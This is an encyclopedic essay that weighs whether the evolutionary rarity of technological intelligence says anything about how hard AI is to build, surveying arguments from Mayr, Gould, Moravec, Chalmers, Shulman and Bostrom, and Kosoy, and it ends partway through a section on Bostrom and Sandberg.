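# Does the rarity of intelligence in evolution show that it is hard to engineer?

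## What is rare, and what rarity could be evidence of

In the history of life on Earth, one lineage has come to build technology. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) dates the origin of life to 3.7 to 4.0 billion years ago and *Homo sapiens* to roughly 300,000 years ago, so our species has existed for less than a hundredth of one percent of that time. People have often used this record to judge how hard artificial intelligence is to build, because evolution produced human minds without a designer. They disagree about what the record shows, partly because the word "intelligence" covers two things with very different histories.

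Biologists know of only one lineage with technological intelligence, the human-level ability to reason, accumulate culture and build technology. *Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026) defines cognition as the mental processes behind perception, learning, decision-making and memory. Complex animal cognition is the flexible learning, memory, problem-solving and tool use that apes, crows, elephants and octopuses show. It appears in many branches of the tree of life, often in animals whose last shared ancestor had very little of it.

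The standard case is the octopus. Its last common ancestor with humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, according to Shulman and Bostrom (2012) in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* Yet octopuses have good memories, communicate by visual signals and use tools. Crows, whose line split from that of mammals some 300 million years ago, make tools in the wild. Without any training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a vertical tube. The review *Time in mind* adds the cuttlefish, which can remember where and under what conditions it learned that a signal meant food, although its brain has nothing like the mammalian hippocampus. Even insects have some of these skills. Dornhaus, in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"*, lists evidence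 that they use tools, plan and recognize individuals.

The experiments show that distant lineages have independently come to solve similar problems, but not that a single general faculty evolved repeatedly. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* disputes that idea, which comparative psychologists commonly assume. Dornhaus also points out that whether an animal has one cognitive skill is a poor guide to whether it has the others.

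How far humans stand apart from other animals is debated. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) find nearly all the usual ingredients of human intelligence, such as tool use, problem-solving and following another's gaze, in other species, so most of the differences seem to be of degree. Dornhaus agrees that other species share these ingredients but argues that none comes near humans in abstract thought, open-ended language or how much one generation can pass on to the next. The two positions are compatible. As far as anyone knows, the combination of these abilities, at a level high enough to support technology, has appeared only once.

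### Natural selection

Natural selection is the spread of heritable variants whose carriers leave more offspring than other individuals do. Suppose that one animal in a thousand carries a variant that gives it one percent more surviving offspring, and that offspring copy their parent. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by one percent each generation, and after about 700 generations the carriers make up half the population. New variants arise by random mutation. *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation* stresses that selection can work only on the bodies and behaviour that already exist. A variant that reduces its carrier's number of offspring today will tend to disappear, even if it would have been the first stage of something very useful a million years later. Dornhaus notes that a trait can spread because it helps the individuals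 that carry it and still drive their species extinct.

For the same reason, selection does not push steadily towards more intelligence. It favours a trait only when, on balance, the trait increases the number of surviving offspring. Dornhaus illustrates this with bees. Some cactus bees of the American Southwest feed from a single species of cactus and need to learn almost nothing, because they hatch able to recognise the right flower. Bumble bees can learn to feed from nearly any flower, and even from contraptions that scientists build, but a young bumble bee may take a long time to learn what a flower is. Where the flowers stay the same for many generations, the cactus bee's way is better because it wastes no time on learning. Brains also use a lot of energy, so a bigger one can leave an animal worse off.

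### Why a trait might arise only once

In *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996), an exchange about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, the biologist Ernst Mayr observed that eyes and bioluminescence have evolved independently scores of times, but high intelligence only once. He could think of only two reasons: either selection does not favour high intelligence, or high intelligence is extraordinarily difficult to acquire. The first would mean that high intelligence brings little fitness benefit. The second concerns design difficulty, which is how hard it is for a given search process to find a working design, regardless of how useful that design would be.

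Other biologists have lengthened the list. De Duve (2005), in *General Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on one-off events in the history of life, distinguishes seven kinds of explanation for them. Mills and colleagues work with three: the event was improbable, or its first occurrence prevented later ones, or it happened several times and the evidence of the other occasions has vanished. Most of these possibilities fit into one rough product:

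*observed origins ≈ lineages available × chance that conditions favour the trait × chance that selection finds a path to it × chance that it survives to be counted*

This product is a way to keep track of the chances, not a law of biology. The chances differ between lineages, and an early origin can change the chances of everything that comes after. But the product separates questions that the word "rare" combines, and only the chance that selection finds a path has to do with design.

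Mayr assumed that there are 30 million living species and that a species lasts 100,000 years on average, and estimated that perhaps 50 billion species have existed, one of which founded a civilisation. Dornhaus shows how much the odds of human-like intelligence depend on what counts as a chance to evolve it. If every species now on Earth had one chance, the odds are about one in 10 million. If the first species to evolve it prevents the rest from doing so, the planet had only one chance, and the success rate is 100 percent. Mayr's 50 billion species, a great many of them bacteria or beetles, clearly did not have 50 billion independent chances. A proper count would include extinct species and leave out those too closely related to have had separate chances, and nobody has the figures for it.

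Whether conditions favour the trait depends on how much it improves fitness and on whether the niche has room for more lineages with it. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) separates the strength of selection for a trait within an ecological niche from the niche's capacity, which governs how many lineages can evolve the trait side by side. A trait can greatly benefit the first lineage that has it without benefiting the next.

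Design difficulty affects the chance that selection finds a path to intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom describe two extremes. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth run of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life end up with such brains. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are scarce and no smooth path leads to them, so only one in 10 to the power of 1,000 planets with life ever produces human-level brains. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that intelligence had evolved there.

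An innovation can also look rare because other lineages that evolved it died out. Lineages that evolve something new are often small, and small lineages die out easily. Mills and colleagues give the example of *Paulinella*, an amoeba that took in a photosynthetic bacterium roughly 100 million years ago and turned it into something close to a chloroplast. Biologists had long thought that only the ancestors of algae and plants had done this. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly never have recognised what they were. Mills and colleagues also suggest that intelligence may have arisen more than once among the hominins, the human branch of the apes, and that modern humans then drove the others to extinction, though whether they did so to the Neanderthals is still disputed.

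Some invented numbers show why a single origin settles so little. Each column below describes a different imaginary world with a million lineages.

| | Rarely worth having, easy to design | Often worth having, hard to design | Easy to design, usually lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineages available | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance that conditions favour the trait | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
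| Chance that selection finds a path | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance that it survives to be counted | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected number of observed origins | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the left-hand world, only two lineages live in conditions where the trait would be useful, and one of them evolves it. In the middle world, 100,000 lineages would benefit from the trait, but only one finds a path to it. The chance of finding a path is 50,000 times higher in the left-hand world, yet a biologist who could only count origins couldn't tell the two worlds apart. The count also depends on luck. If origins are independent and the expected number is three, exactly one will occur about 15 percent of the time. Even an expected number far below one is hard to rule out, because a world with no origins would have no one to count them.

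Phototrophy, the use of light as a source of energy, is a real case of this ambiguity. It first appeared at least 3.5 billion years ago, and biologists know of only two independent origins, one based on chlorophyll and the other on retinal, a much simpler pigment. Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026), in *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, modelled how much energy each system yields for the protein it requires. The chlorophyll system did better in dim light and the retinal system in bright light, with the crossover at about 186 micromoles of photons per square metre per second. Because the two systems cover the whole range of light levels and new systems start out inefficient, a third would lose to one or the other wherever it appeared. Burnetti and colleagues conclude that phototrophy may be fairly easy to evolve and that it is rare because the existing systems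 outcompete new ones.

The model gives good reason to think that newcomers would fail today, but it does not measure how easily they would arise. For that, the argument relies on two quite different systems having both appeared early. Crowding also explains less about the rarity of technological intelligence. It might explain why no second species has developed it since humans did, but not why the niche stayed empty for hundreds of millions of years when there were already animals with brains.

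### From evolution to engineering

If someone showed that selection had great trouble finding a path to technological intelligence, that would be evidence of design difficulty for evolution. Engineering difficulty is the effort, computation and insight people need to build a system with a given ability. Inferring engineering difficulty from design difficulty requires a further premise, and optimists and pessimists need different premises.

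Shulman and Bostrom state the optimist's premise that if it was not hard for evolution to produce human intelligence, it is not extremely difficult for engineers to produce a machine equivalent. They say support for this premise has to come from outside the evolutionary record, for instance from the general growth of human skill at solving problems. They add that anyone with enough faith in engineers therefore doesn't need the evolutionary argument. The pessimist has to assume that what was hard for evolution is also hard for engineers. Neither premise implies the other. People might be better than evolution at everything, in which case the optimist's premise holds and the pessimist's fails.

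The wheel gives a small reason to doubt the pessimist's premise. Hannun notes that it is thought to have evolved only once, in the rotating flagellum with which bacteria swim, yet it is simple to design. The wheel is not evidence against the optimist's premise, because a counterexample to that would be an ability that evolves readily but that engineers cannot reproduce. Writing in 2021, Hannun classed human-like intelligence separately from the wheel, as neither simple to design directly nor prone to evolve repeatedly.

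The debate has produced three main views. The first is that a trait that appeared once among so many lineages is probably hard to design by any method, so artificial intelligence is likely to be hard to build. The biological premise comes from writers on extraterrestrial life such as Mayr and from *Paleontological Tests* (2007), which argues that evolution does not converge on human-like intelligence. The second view, which Shulman and Bostrom attribute to the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers, is that engineers can probably produce human-level intelligence before long, since a blind process already has. The third is that the evolutionary record is almost no guide for engineers either way, because natural selection was never directed at intelligence and engineers work differently.

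## The view that rarity points to a hard problem

The biological side of this view comes from a dispute about whether there is intelligent life on other planets. In 1960 the astronomer Frank Drake carried out the first radio search for signals from other civilisations, and some biologists doubted that there was anyone to send them. Other writers added the premise about machines, which was not part of the biologists' arguments.

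### The case from biology

The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson made the case in 1964 in "The Nonprevalence of Humanoids". By a humanoid he meant any natural organism with intelligence comparable to ours, whatever its anatomy. He thought it fairly likely that suitable planets exist and less likely, though still possible, that life arises on one. But he judged the chance that evolution would then produce humanoids almost negligible. Conway Morris (2003), in *The non-prevalence of humanoids?*, points out that Simpson still thought the number of planets with life must be quite large in so big a universe.

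Simpson's reason was that every species results from a long series of particular events. "If the causal chain had been different, Homo sapiens would not exist," he wrote (quoted on daviddarling.info). For humans to evolve again, a planet would need essentially the same history as Earth's for billions of years.

That is a good argument against finding humans elsewhere, but a weaker one against finding humanoids in Simpson's broad sense, because they could arise through some other history. In his exchange with Mayr, the astronomer Carl Sagan objected that what matters is whether some creature can build and operate radio telescopes, whatever route it took to get there. Each route may be very unlikely even if the chance that life takes at least one of them is substantial. If there were a million independent routes, each with a one-in-a-million chance, the chance that at least one succeeds would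 be about 63 percent, but nobody knows how many routes there are.

Mayr relied more on the number of lineages that never became intelligent. For some two billion years the only living things were cells without a nucleus, and none of their perhaps 50 to 100 lineages led to intelligence. Fungi and plants never produced it either. The animals split into 60 to 80 major groups, and Mayr thought only the one that includes vertebrates had produced genuine intelligence. Among vertebrates only the mammals reached high intelligence, and among some 24 orders of mammals only the primates did. The human line separated from that of the chimpanzees about 5 million years ago, but the big modern brain is less than 300,000 years old. Mayr cited a suggestion that human babies could have slow-growing brains only once their mothers had stopped living in trees and had their arms free to carry them. He concluded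 that high intelligence seems to need a complex combination of rare, favourable circumstances.

The list of failures is impressive evidence that high intelligence is rare, but it does not settle which of Mayr's two explanations, little benefit or great difficulty, is right. Anyone could draw up a similar list for the elephant's trunk, which also belongs to one small branch of the mammals.

In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the Harvard palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to the time of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed that preserves some of the earliest complex animals, and letting it run again. He called the chance that anything like human intelligence would evolve again "vanishingly small", in a passage quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *Replaying the Tape of Life*. This is a stronger claim than Simpson's argument about humans, because "anything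 like" also includes Sagan's builders of radio telescopes.

Bayesian Spectacles also gives a determinist's objection. If evolution were rerun from an identical start, the same laws of nature would produce the same result, including humans. The experiment is interesting only if each run starts from slightly different conditions, in which case it tests how sensitive the outcome is to small changes. But an outcome can be sensitive without being hard to produce. For example, getting heads is not hard, even though how a coin lands depends on tiny details of the toss.

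In the PBS interview *Stephen Jay Gould*, Gould noted that only one of a million named species has human intelligence, and that it belongs to a minor order with fewer than 200 species. He reasoned that if intelligence were "so obviously a Darwinian benefit, and easy to achieve", other lineages would have it. The inference is fair, but it shows only that intelligence is not both obviously beneficial and easy to achieve, so both of Mayr's explanations remain open.

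In *Paleontological Tests*, the astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver challenged the main evidence for the opposite view. Drake and Sagan believed that the fossil record shows a general trend towards bigger brains. They relied mostly on Harry Jerison, who measured the skulls of living and fossil animals and compared their brain sizes after adjusting for body size. On Jerison's graph, the line leading to humans climbs over 200 million years. Lineweaver replied that it climbs because we chose to plot the trait in which we are extreme. Nose length plotted along the ancestry of elephants would also rise steadily, yet nobody thinks that evolution tends towards long noses. Most other lines on Jerison's graph, including those of monkeys and apes, stayed roughly level after they split from ours.

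The exceptions include birds, dolphins, and hoofed animals and carnivores, whose brains all grew after their lines had split from the human one. Lineweaver discounts these cases because the animals inherited so much of the same equipment as humans. He makes the same point about eyes. The animals that evolved them separately had common ancestors for about 3.5 billion years and have been apart for only about 500 million, so they were "working in the same workshop, with the same tools". He adds that dolphins have had large brains for some 20 million years without building a radio telescope. An animal that lives underwater and has no hands may need more than a large brain to build one.

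The shared inheritance is a strong reason not to expect big brains on other planets, where life would have started with different traits. It is weaker evidence about difficulty on Earth, since bigger brains may be quite easy to evolve for any animal that already has a head and neurons. Lineweaver also reads the level lines on the graph as a sign that selection was not favouring larger brains. If he is right, most lineages kept the same brain size because a larger brain gave them no net advantage, which is no evidence that evolution could not have produced one.

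Dornhaus has a more recent explanation with a similar consequence. It seems to her that selection for producing more offspring is not enough to explain the human brain. She thinks the most plausible cause is sexual selection, in which a trait becomes exaggerated because it impresses mates, as the peacock's tail did. Human-like intelligence might then be a rare accident on any planet, but rarity with this cause would not show that minds are hard to design.

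### From scarce designs to hard engineering

To conclude from this rarity that machine intelligence is hard to build, the pessimist has to suppose that intelligence is rare because workable designs are scarce. Shulman and Bostrom state this possibility most clearly in their Hard Intelligence scenario, in which no smooth path leads to human-level minds. They do not endorse the scenario, and the tiny odds in it are assumed, not estimated. But they find the evidence consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve, under some ways of allowing for the fact that we were bound to find ourselves on a planet where it had evolved.

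Guessing a password shows why the lack of a smooth path matters so much. There are about 141 trillion possible passwords of ten lower-case letters. A guesser who learns only whether the whole password is right needs about 70 trillion attempts on average. A guesser who learns each time which letters are in the right place needs at most 26, by trying all a's, then all b's and so on. Natural selection works like the second guesser when each small improvement brings a small reward, but in Hard Intelligence those rewards are missing.

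Even with fast computers, a laboratory that tested designs blindly would try far fewer than evolution has. Shulman and Bostrom mention a very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. A laboratory that tested a billion designs a second on each of a billion computers would get through about 3 × 10^27 in a century. If evolution had almost no chance of producing intelligence with all those creatures, the laboratory would have even less. The best reason to think that people would face the same problem as evolution is that the scarcity of algorithms that work does not depend on who is looking for them.

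Few people seem to have argued openly that AI is hard to build because evolution was lucky to produce intelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks also argued from how long evolution took, but he concluded that perception and movement are the hard part and reasoning is fairly simple. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, drew the pessimistic conclusion in an online essay, *Computation complexity of AGI design*. She saw a "significant probability" that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is intractable to build from scratch. "Evolution only solved this problem because of anthropic reasons," she wrote. She meant an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only observers who exist can collect evidence. In an infinite universe, intelligence evolves somewhere even if it is extremely improbable, and observers find themselves only in places where it did.

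Kosoy treated designing an AGI as a search for a computer program that scores high on a hypothetical test of intelligence. She conjectured that the work of finding the best program grows exponentially with the program's length. If each extra bit doubled the work, a program 100 bits longer would take about 10³⁰ times as much.

Kosoy supported the conjecture with analogies but offered no proof. One was with NP-complete problems, whose solutions are easy to check but for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A fast method for any one of them would yield fast methods for the whole class. That seems too good to be true, and Kosoy thought the same of an AGI, a "magic wand" to which people could delegate every problem they had. She also pointed to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data. No computer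 can carry it out in full. A computer can do it if each program is limited to T steps, but the slow-down is on the order of T × 2^T, or about 10^32 when T is 100.

The timing of human evolution seemed to conflict with Kosoy's argument. In the physicist Brandon Carter's hard-steps model, very unlikely steps tend to fall roughly evenly across the time available, but the decisive step is commonly thought to have come between chimpanzees and humans, near the end of a long history. To resolve this, Kosoy divided intelligence into an easy module, which improves gradually under natural selection, and a hard module, which contains most of the complexity and appears all at once, by luck.

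On this account, our ancestors first had an early version of the easy module, which worked with a substitute for the hard one, a rough heuristic that could handle many problems within a fairly narrow range. Then the hard module evolved in some chimpanzee-like ancestor. Natural selection quickly adapted the easy module to work with it, producing *Homo sapiens*. Human intelligence could therefore have developed quickly at the end even though its main component was extremely unlikely to evolve.

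Kosoy noted that her account would be less plausible if one of our gradually evolved traits had appeared just before the very unlikely step, because such a step should normally come only after a long wait. The best candidate she could think of was hands, which she dated to about 100 million years ago. She judged that 100 million years was not short enough to rule her account out, compared with the roughly 600 million years left before Earth loses its trees.

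Readers of the essay found weaknesses in the mathematics. One pointed out that random sequences are maximally complex but trivial to produce. Anyone can toss a coin a thousand times in an hour or two and get a sequence that nobody could hope to repeat. Engineers likewise need only a program that is intelligent enough, not the shortest or best one. This objection resembles Sagan's reply to Simpson. Another reader observed that a problem can be exponentially hard in general and still be easy at the sizes that matter in practice. Kosoy agreed that human-level AGI might be feasible even if her conjecture were true. She described her argument as "handwaving" and later called its treatment of selection effects "unforgivably oversimplified".

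The timing of the lucky step is also in doubt. A commenter thought it should come before chimpanzees, which already seem to solve problems and have some self-awareness, and Kosoy admitted she was not very confident about when it happened. Mills and colleagues think the basis for treating human intelligence as a hard step at all is uncertain.

Even if good designs are very scarce, people don't have to search for them the way evolution did. Evolution can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse, though a better one exists further away. Shulman and Bostrom describe how an early type of nervous system could spread into every available niche and keep out a rarer type that could have led to human-level minds. They accept that engineers might reach similar dead ends, but they think people are better able to abandon an approach and try another. Engineers can also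 set a series of gradually harder tests, which would supply some of the small rewards that Hard Intelligence lacks, but only if there are halfway designs that can pass the easier tests.

Engineers can also study working brains, which evolution could not. Kosoy accepted this and proposed that people reverse-engineer the human brain, then either improve its easy module or copy the hard one and write the rest from scratch. Her pessimism therefore applies only to building a mind without copying one. She also exempted narrow systems such as chess programs, because they lack the human ability to find patterns and solve problems in almost any domain. Today's language models count against her account, because they handle a very wide range of problems and their builders did not reverse-engineer the brain. A defender could answer that the models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and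 so from minds that already had the hard module.

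## The view that evolution's success points to a solvable problem

Optimists also start from evolution's single success in producing intelligence, but they conclude that people, who can plan, should be able to repeat it. Hans Moravec made this argument in the 1970s, based on the variety of clever animals, and David Chalmers condensed it into two premises in 2010.

### Moravec's animals

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) argued that intelligence is easier to build than people sometimes assume. His main evidence was that it had evolved in several lineages. He described a film in which an octopus finds a lobster inside a fishbowl sealed with a cork. After repeatedly probing the bowl and retreating to its lair, the octopus comes out, holds the bowl with three arms and pulls on the cork with a fourth. He also reported that crows and ravens can take in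 up to seven objects without counting, compared with three or four for people, and that most birds outperform every mammal except the higher primates at generalising from particular cases. Birds do this with forebrain regions that mammals lack, which Moravec took as a sign that similar mental functions had evolved independently.

Moravec then argued that evolution and technology face the same obstacle, which is that the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts. If a device has 20 parts and each can be any of ten kinds, there are 10^20 combinations. A designer who can separately perfect four sub-assemblies of five parts needs only about 400,000 trials, plus some more to fit them together. Evolution worked in such stages, from proteins to cells to organs to animals, and so do engineers. He concluded that anything too difficult for our technology to build should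 not turn up in nature either, and that designing the equal of anything that has evolved is "not an impossibly difficult task".

This view is false as a claim about the technology of any particular year, since nobody could build a bee in 1976. It is more plausible as a claim about what technology can eventually do, but then it doesn't establish when.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976) is a set of notes on another of Moravec's papers, from the computer files of his adviser John McCarthy. It objects to Moravec's case for neural networks because "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". That is a good reason not to assume that machines must work as animals do, but it barely weakens the optimist's argument, which needs only the reverse, that engineers can reach whatever evolution reached.

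A more serious limit is that Moravec's examples are evidence only about complex animal cognition. The octopus and the crow make it less likely that minds like theirs were a fluke, but he acknowledged that no species except humans had developed a technological culture. The evidence that evolution can produce technological intelligence therefore still comes from one case.

Moravec later used the same animals to recommend a method. Clams and octopuses are both molluscs, but clams stay put while octopuses roam. In *Robots That Rove* (1984), Moravec inferred that intelligence follows from mobility and that mobile robots were the most likely route to true AI. His 1988 book *Mind Children*, according to Kirkus Reviews, proposed adding sensory and motor skills to robots bit by bit, as evolution had done with animals. This advice goes beyond the original argument. As Shulman and Bostrom point out,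 the fact that intelligence evolved implies that an evolutionary process is one way to produce it, not the only way or the easiest.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used evolution to support the opening step of a longer argument, that machines will one day far exceed human intelligence. By AI he meant a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. His evolutionary argument has two premises and a conclusion:

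1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution did that, then people can produce AI before long.
3. So people will produce AI before long, unless something stops them.

"Before long" meant within centuries, and the things that might stop people included disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. Chalmers supported the second premise by arguing that evolution starts without intelligence or forethought, so people should in principle be able to use theirs to get the same result much faster.

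He saw several ways to resist the argument. Evolution might have had supernatural help, depended on processes that are not mechanical, needed a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or required an enormous amount of luck. To clarify the argument, he added the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that they concern only an evolution that worked by ordinary means and without extraordinary luck. This makes the second premise easier to accept but the first harder. It is about as certain as anything in biology that evolution produced human intelligence, but our existence is not enough to establish that it did so without extraordinary luck.

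### Shulman and Bostrom's two versions

Shulman and Bostrom found two different arguments in what Moravec and Chalmers had written. One treats evolution's success as a clue to how hard the problem is, whatever method engineers use. They call it the argument from problem difficulty, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence was not hard for evolution.
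3. If it was not hard for evolution, then building a machine of human-level intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.
5. So engineers will build such a machine before long.

Shulman and Bostrom accept the fact about evolution and are willing to grant the step from "not extremely difficult" to "before too long", so the argument therefore depends on premises 2 and 3. "Not hard" refers to their Non-hard Intelligence scenario. Premise 2 is doubtful because we would find that intelligence had evolved here even if that scenario were false. Premise 3, the optimist's premise, needs support from outside the evolutionary record.

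In the argument from evolutionary algorithms, people do not have to be cleverer than evolution at all. They rerun it. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that makes many varied candidates, keeps the ones that score best on some test, varies those and repeats. The argument keeps the first two premises above and continues differently:

3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to do as much searching and selecting, in a humanly practical time, as natural selection did in our evolutionary past.
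4. So people will before long be able to evolve systems with human-level intelligence.

This version relies on a forecast about computing power instead of faith in human ingenuity, and people can at least try to check the forecast. Shulman and Bostrom tried, and judged that even another century of steady hardware progress would not make the computation feasible unless engineers could search far more efficiently than nature. Some ways to reduce the computation are obvious. For example, machines run on electricity, so engineers don't have to evolve the chemistry cells use to obtain energy. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether all the reductions together would be enough, so they fell back on the argument from problem difficulty.

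Premise 2 matters just as much to someone who plans to rerun evolution. If Earth was one lucky planet among a vast number, simulating a single planet's history would almost certainly fail, and people would have to simulate many to succeed once.

### The worry about circularity

Shulman and Bostrom warn that premise 3 of the argument from problem difficulty can easily beg the question. People who are already confident enough in engineers don't need the evolutionary evidence, and everyone else needs a reason to think that engineers can produce intelligence as evolution did.

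Suppose, for illustration, that the evolutionary evidence raises everyone's confidence from 50 to 80 percent that human intelligence was not hard to evolve. How much this changes their view of AI depends on what they already think engineers can do.

| Prior view of engineers | Chance they succeed if intelligence was not hard to evolve | Chance they succeed if it was hard to evolve | Overall chance before the evidence | Overall chance after it |
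|---|---|---|---|---|
| They can solve nearly anything | 99% | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| They struggle where evolution struggled | 90% | 20% | 55% | 76% |
| They cannot manage anything so complex | 10% | 5% | 7.5% | 9% |

Only the person in the middle row learns much, because only that person thinks evolution's difficulties and engineers' difficulties are correlated. That belief already contains much of the pessimist's premise that what was hard for evolution will also be hard for people. So the argument is not circular for everyone, but it is useful only to people who already have some reason to link the two kinds of difficulty.

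In the slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman argues that if evolution can produce a feature, that puts an upper bound on how difficult the feature is to produce. Evolution has huge populations and many generations, while people have less time and fewer resources but can use theory, planning and foresight. If intelligent search is much faster than blind search, the difficulty for people should be well below the bound. Shulman adds that the speed-up may vary from problem to problem.

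The optimist's case depends heavily on how much faster engineering is than evolution. A speed-up of a hundred million would turn a billion years of evolution into ten years of engineering, but a speed-up of a million would leave a thousand years of work. Shulman names fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that were relatively hard for evolution and relatively easy for modern civilisation. These examples show that people can achieve things evolution did not, but the optimist needs evidence that people can reproduce what evolution did achieve. Engineers' record with evolved abilities such as flight and sonar is a better test of that.

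### Objections to Chalmers's second premise

Chalmers's paper drew 26 replies in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, a few of which addressed the inference that engineers can produce intelligence because evolution did. In the symposium's opening essay, *Introduction*, Awret (2012) reports that the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky found neither Chalmers's evolutionary argument nor his argument from brain emulation convincing as a reason to expect AI soon. Plotnitsky worried that if the evolution of intelligence depended on an enormously complex history, people might be unable to reproduce it within centuries.

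Chalmers (2012), in a reply also titled *The Singularity*, agreed that hundreds of millions of years of evolution must involve far more complexity than a brain does. But he argued that people would not have to reproduce that history, only find a process that also produces an intelligent system, perhaps by a quite different route. He admitted that he had no decisive argument that such a route is within our reach, but said he would be surprised if it were not. His reply shows that we cannot infer how complex every route must be from the complexity of evolution's, but it does not show that a short route exists.

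Other critics feared that AI would lack something that human intelligence needs. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen thought it needs a body in a rich environment, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn thought it needs culture. These objections matter to the evolutionary argument because evolution did not produce technological intelligence in isolated brains. Chalmers answered that if bodies and culture are essential, engineers can give a machine a robotic body and the company of other intelligent systems. That answers the objections in principle but makes the engineering task larger.

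Chalmers took the problem of luck more seriously. He accepted Shulman and Bostrom's point that the evolution of intelligence might have been an extraordinary accident that we were bound to observe. He thought the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses was evidence against this, but not conclusive. He therefore gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on brain emulation. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the simulation will be an AI. This argument doesn't depend on how likely the brain was to evolve, because that likelihood doesn't affect how hard the brain is to copy.

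Many of Chalmers's opponents dispute the later steps of his case rather than the evolutionary argument. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes that they would then improve themselves at an accelerating rate. Awret notes that the AI researcher Drew McDermott denied that artificial evolution is an extendible method, one that people could easily improve to produce still more intelligent systems. Both could be right even if evolution's success is excellent evidence that people can build a machine as intelligent as a human.

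### Possible, feasible and soon

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims about intelligence. The first is that it is possible, meaning that the laws of physics allow matter to have it. The second is that building it is feasible, meaning that people could do so with knowledge and resources they can realistically obtain. The third is that it will be built soon.

Evolution's success proves that intelligence is possible, at least in brains. The proof holds even if evolution was lucky, because one example is enough. Extending it to machines also requires assuming that intelligent behaviour doesn't depend on anything found only in living tissue. Chalmers defended this assumption by measuring intelligence by what a system does, which leaves open whether the system is conscious.

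The argument shows that engineering intelligence is feasible only if we accept two disputed premises, that intelligence was not hard to evolve and that engineers can match evolution on tasks that were not hard for it. Even if both are true, the argument does not identify a workable method. Chalmers listed brain emulation, artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning as possible routes to AI, and doubted only direct programming. Machine learning has since produced most of the progress, without anyone re-creating evolutionary history.

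The argument supports a date only if "not extremely difficult" means "soon", and a feasible task can still take centuries. Moravec wrote in 1976 that the examples in nature should give us confidence of matching them in about the time that other technologies had taken. But his actual forecasts came from estimates of the brain's computing power and the falling price of computers, and they changed while the evidence from nature stayed the same. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that in the mid-1970s he thought a trillion operations a second would be enough and that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could provide them in about ten years. By the mid-1980s he had raised the figure to ten trillion and expected a 10,000-dollar computer to reach it by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised it again to 100 trillion and expected a 1,000-dollar machine to reach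 it by about 2030.

Chalmers did not base his timeline on evolution either. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He reasoned that software was a bigger obstacle than hardware and that every approach to AI had so far proved harder than its pioneers expected.

Forecasters now rely on other evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews surveys of experts, prediction markets and models based on trends in computing. By early 2026, the central estimates from the markets and the computing models were in the 2030s. In the latest large survey, from 2023, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median date for the full automation of labour,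 which also depends on businesses adopting the machines, was 2116.

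## The view that evolution's record says little about engineering

Pessimists and optimists both use evolution's record as a guide to how hard intelligence is to build. The third view is that the record is a poor guide in either direction, because natural selection and engineering are too different. In its strongest form, this view implies that engineers' chances of success are about the same whether intelligence was hard or easy to evolve.

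### Why evolution leaves improvements unmade

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) discuss when people can hope to improve on evolution's work. They wrote about drugs and other ways of enhancing human beings, but their test also applies to AI. The test is to ask why, if a change would be an improvement, we have not already evolved that way. They give three kinds of answer, and each allows people to do better than evolution in some respect, even if people are much worse designers than evolution.

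One argument is that engineers face different trade-offs from evolution. The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, and in newborns the share is about 60 percent. When food was scarce, a brain that needed more energy was a serious disadvantage. A baby's head also had to fit through the birth canal, and walking upright limited how wide that could be. A data centre can draw as much power as its owner will pay for, and birth doesn't limit its size. So the end of growth in human brain size is not much evidence that a larger mind is hard to design. Bostrom and Sandberg add that the brain grew rapidly in the human lineage, which suggests that fairly simple genetic mechanisms control its size.

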